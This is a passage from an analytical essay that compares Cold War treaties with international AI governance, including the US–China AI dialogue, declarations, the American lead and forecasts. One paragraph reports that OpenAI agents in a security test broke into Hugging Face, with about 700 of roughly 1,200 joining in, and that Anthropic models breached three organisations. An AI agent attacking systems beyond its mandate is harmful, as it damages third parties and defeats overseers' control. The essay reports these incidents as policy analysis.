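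Regroup Playbook prefers the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model. At the Chicago conference of 1944, the United States and Britain could not agree on routes and fares, so governments left those to separate deals and set common technical standards. Airlines and pilots can also report mistakes without fear that courts will use the reports against them. A similar system might have encouraged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. But aviation rules make flying safer without limiting how capable aircraft may become, so this model is better suited to preventing accidents than to restraining an AI race.

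### What could still carry over

Inspection rights are the strongest candidate for transfer to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency and START show that states can open sites on their own territory to inspectors, who in the case of AI could count chips and data centres. The Antarctic Treaty's right to inspect anywhere at any time is a less realistic model, since governments will want to protect military sites and trade secrets.

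A freeze on disputed questions, like the one on Antarctic claims, could help AI negotiators. For example, an agreement could provide that accepting inspectors does not affect either side's position on American chip export controls. But the Antarctic freeze also stopped claims from growing stronger, whereas such a clause cannot stop a country's lead in AI from growing while the dispute is set aside. The country that is behind therefore has less reason to wait.

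An early scientific body is easier to create than a treaty and could prepare the way for one, as the International Geophysical Year did in Antarctica. The United Nations has already launched a panel on AI. But according to Backovsky and Bryson, the terms of an earlier body, the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020, kept it from developing norms, and its experts were often cut off from the governments that had appointed them. Bryson was one of those experts, so she saw the problems directly but may also have had her own frustrations. An AI panel would also find it harder to get data, because scientists in Antarctica could collect their own, whereas outside researchers need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

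A ban tied to a place is the least likely to transfer. Developers excluded from one territory could train the same model in another, and people in the first territory could still use it over the internet. Non-appropriation also transfers poorly, because companies already own the leading models and the chips that run them. To limit AI, governments would have to restrict work inside their own economies that they currently want to encourage.

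## What governments have agreed on AI so far and what they know of the stakes

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations and one treaty on AI, and have made a few bilateral promises. None of these limits how capable companies may make their models. The best-known argument for agreeing early depends on governments not knowing who will gain, so whether it applies to AI depends on how much the United States and China already know.

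### The size of the American lead

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary widely. In September 2026 President Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In 2025 Scher and colleagues had estimated it at about six months. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

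Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If both models scored around 1,500, the gap would be about 40 points, and the share of people who preferred the American answer would be:

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 56 percent*

This small preference may hide a larger lead in harder work, such as hacking or research. The American advantage in chips is probably more secure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip China can buy from the American company Nvidia is its second-tier H200. In November the US government also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

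Both governments therefore know who is ahead in AI, but not how long the lead will last. In 1966, neither side in the race to the Moon knew for certain who was ahead.

### Money, military use and accidents

AI is already a large industry. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reports nearly $70 billion for its main competitor, OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. In 1982, a company could qualify as a pioneer investor in seabed mining by spending $30 million.

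Armed forces use AI to recognise objects in drone images, analyse intelligence and assess threats, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Bessent has said that hackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks.

Some of the harm has been accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Like the Medicare breach in June, these incidents did far less damage than advocates of a treaty fear from future systems. They resemble Starfish Prime, a nuclear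 test in space that damaged satellites before governments banned such tests.

### What nobody knows yet

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts are decades apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert date for AI that outperforms leading professionals at almost all desk work, assuming it arrives this century. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is roughly a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor without human help. The forecasts differ partly because they define the goal differently. The institute has said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

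A related dispute is whether AI will speed up AI research. If it does, even a short lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Otherwise, rivals can keep copying the leader's methods, and no country can be sure of leading in ten years. Uncertainty about the eventual winner would make agreement easier only in the second case.

The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it used its own models to assess this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

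Governments have also not agreed on where serious danger begins. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on defining thresholds for severe risk, but China did not sign. Companies set their own thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and then released it with restrictions. No other company or government has to use OpenAI's scale. A Chinese commentary on the US-China talks, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argues that the two countries cannot coordinate until they agree on what counts as a major risk.

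### Declarations, a convention and a voluntary accord

The table lists the main agreements apart from those between the United States and China alone.

| Agreement | Parties | Main duties | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Cooperate on understanding AI risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Publish safety plans and set limits for severe risks | Companies' own reports |
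| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the United States, the UK and the European Union, but not China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or the UK | Support open, inclusive and safe AI | None |
| United Nations panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | None for states | None |
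| White House accord, 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Auditors, with no legal penalty |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among them. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt work that protects national security. Each party can apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

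The United Nations panel has 40 scientists, who summarise research but do not tell governments what to do. Its work and the annual dialogue between governments cover only civilian AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had objected to the panel, voted against.

Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The accord could improve safety at American companies, but it places no duty on China or any other state.

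### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments opened a new AI dialogue as part of trade talks in New York, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The next round would be in November according to Chinese state media (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), and by November according to the White House (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

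On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump announced that they would also create "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

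The Chinese foreign ministry gave a more cautious account. It said that AI should remain under human control but, as Centrum.cz pointed out, did not mention specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike.

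The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the separate AI dialogue was set for 27 November. As of 3 December, there was no public account of that session or any result. The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, but five days later, on 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

The incident channel also needs more detail. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks such a channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the first government had to convince the second that this was not a deliberate attack. The Wallstreetcn commentary calls for reporting deadlines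 and consequences for failing to report.

Because the new dialogue began within the trade talks, a trade dispute could disrupt it. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, China threatened countermeasures over the new chip restrictions (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The two militaries have been meeting more often, but in November they were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

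### Calls for more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and said his company would do the same. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments.

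Draft treaties go further. The one by Scher and colleagues would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes strict oversight above a threshold and would let a network of national safety institutes pause development if their audits found unacceptable risks. This plan would allow more useful work to continue, but it would rely on auditors recognising danger in time. Gilad Abiri (2026), a legal scholar writing in Caixin, makes a more modest proposal, suggesting that the next American–Chinese talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

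China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This may reflect real concern about the risks, but a country that is behind in AI also has an interest in rules that restrain the one ahead.

### The case for keeping the lead

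Trump has rejected any deliberate slowdown. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leading country should not open up its technology to a rival. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. He may distinguish a deal with one rival from rules written by many countries, but he has not explained the distinction.

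Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. A country that develops a hacking tool first can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before a rival has the tool. If it slowed down while the rival continued in secret, it could lose the time to make those repairs.

Opponents of early limits can also cite the ceiling on nickel production from the seabed, which states dropped before any mining began. If the experts who expect human-level AI around 2050 are right, limits written now could hold back useful work for decades. Developers can slow down without a treaty, though a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026 after several safety incidents, according to the Associated Press.

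The arguments about the American lead partly conflict. If the United States is more than a year ahead, it could delay a model by three months and still be first. If it is only a few weeks ahead, a delay could lose it the lead, but it also can't be confident of winning a race. A limit that applied equally to both countries would reduce the danger of falling behind, if each could check that the other was complying.

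Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Comparison with the resolutions on space

The non-binding General Assembly resolutions of 1961 and 1963 gave the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty clear rules that both superpowers had already accepted. The closest match among the early steps on AI is the set of promises about human control of weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and according to Bessent, the Shenzhen understanding extends this to other major operations. Neither government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war, so each gives up little by making the promise. The same was true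 of the ban on orbital bombs, which was also hard to verify, as this promise would be. However, the United States and China have not published a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding, whereas the superpowers endorsed a public text in October 1963.

The incident channel also serves both countries, but it forbids nothing. It is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

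Two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 resemble the space resolutions in form. The United States proposed one on safe AI, and China proposed one on helping developing countries to use AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Like the Bletchley Declaration, they had the support of both leading powers but contained no ban that a later treaty could copy.

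The other steps lack that shared support. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the members of the United Nations panel. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention, and the White House accord involves only American companies. A limit on training has even less support from the leading powers because it would restrict the systems they most want to build.
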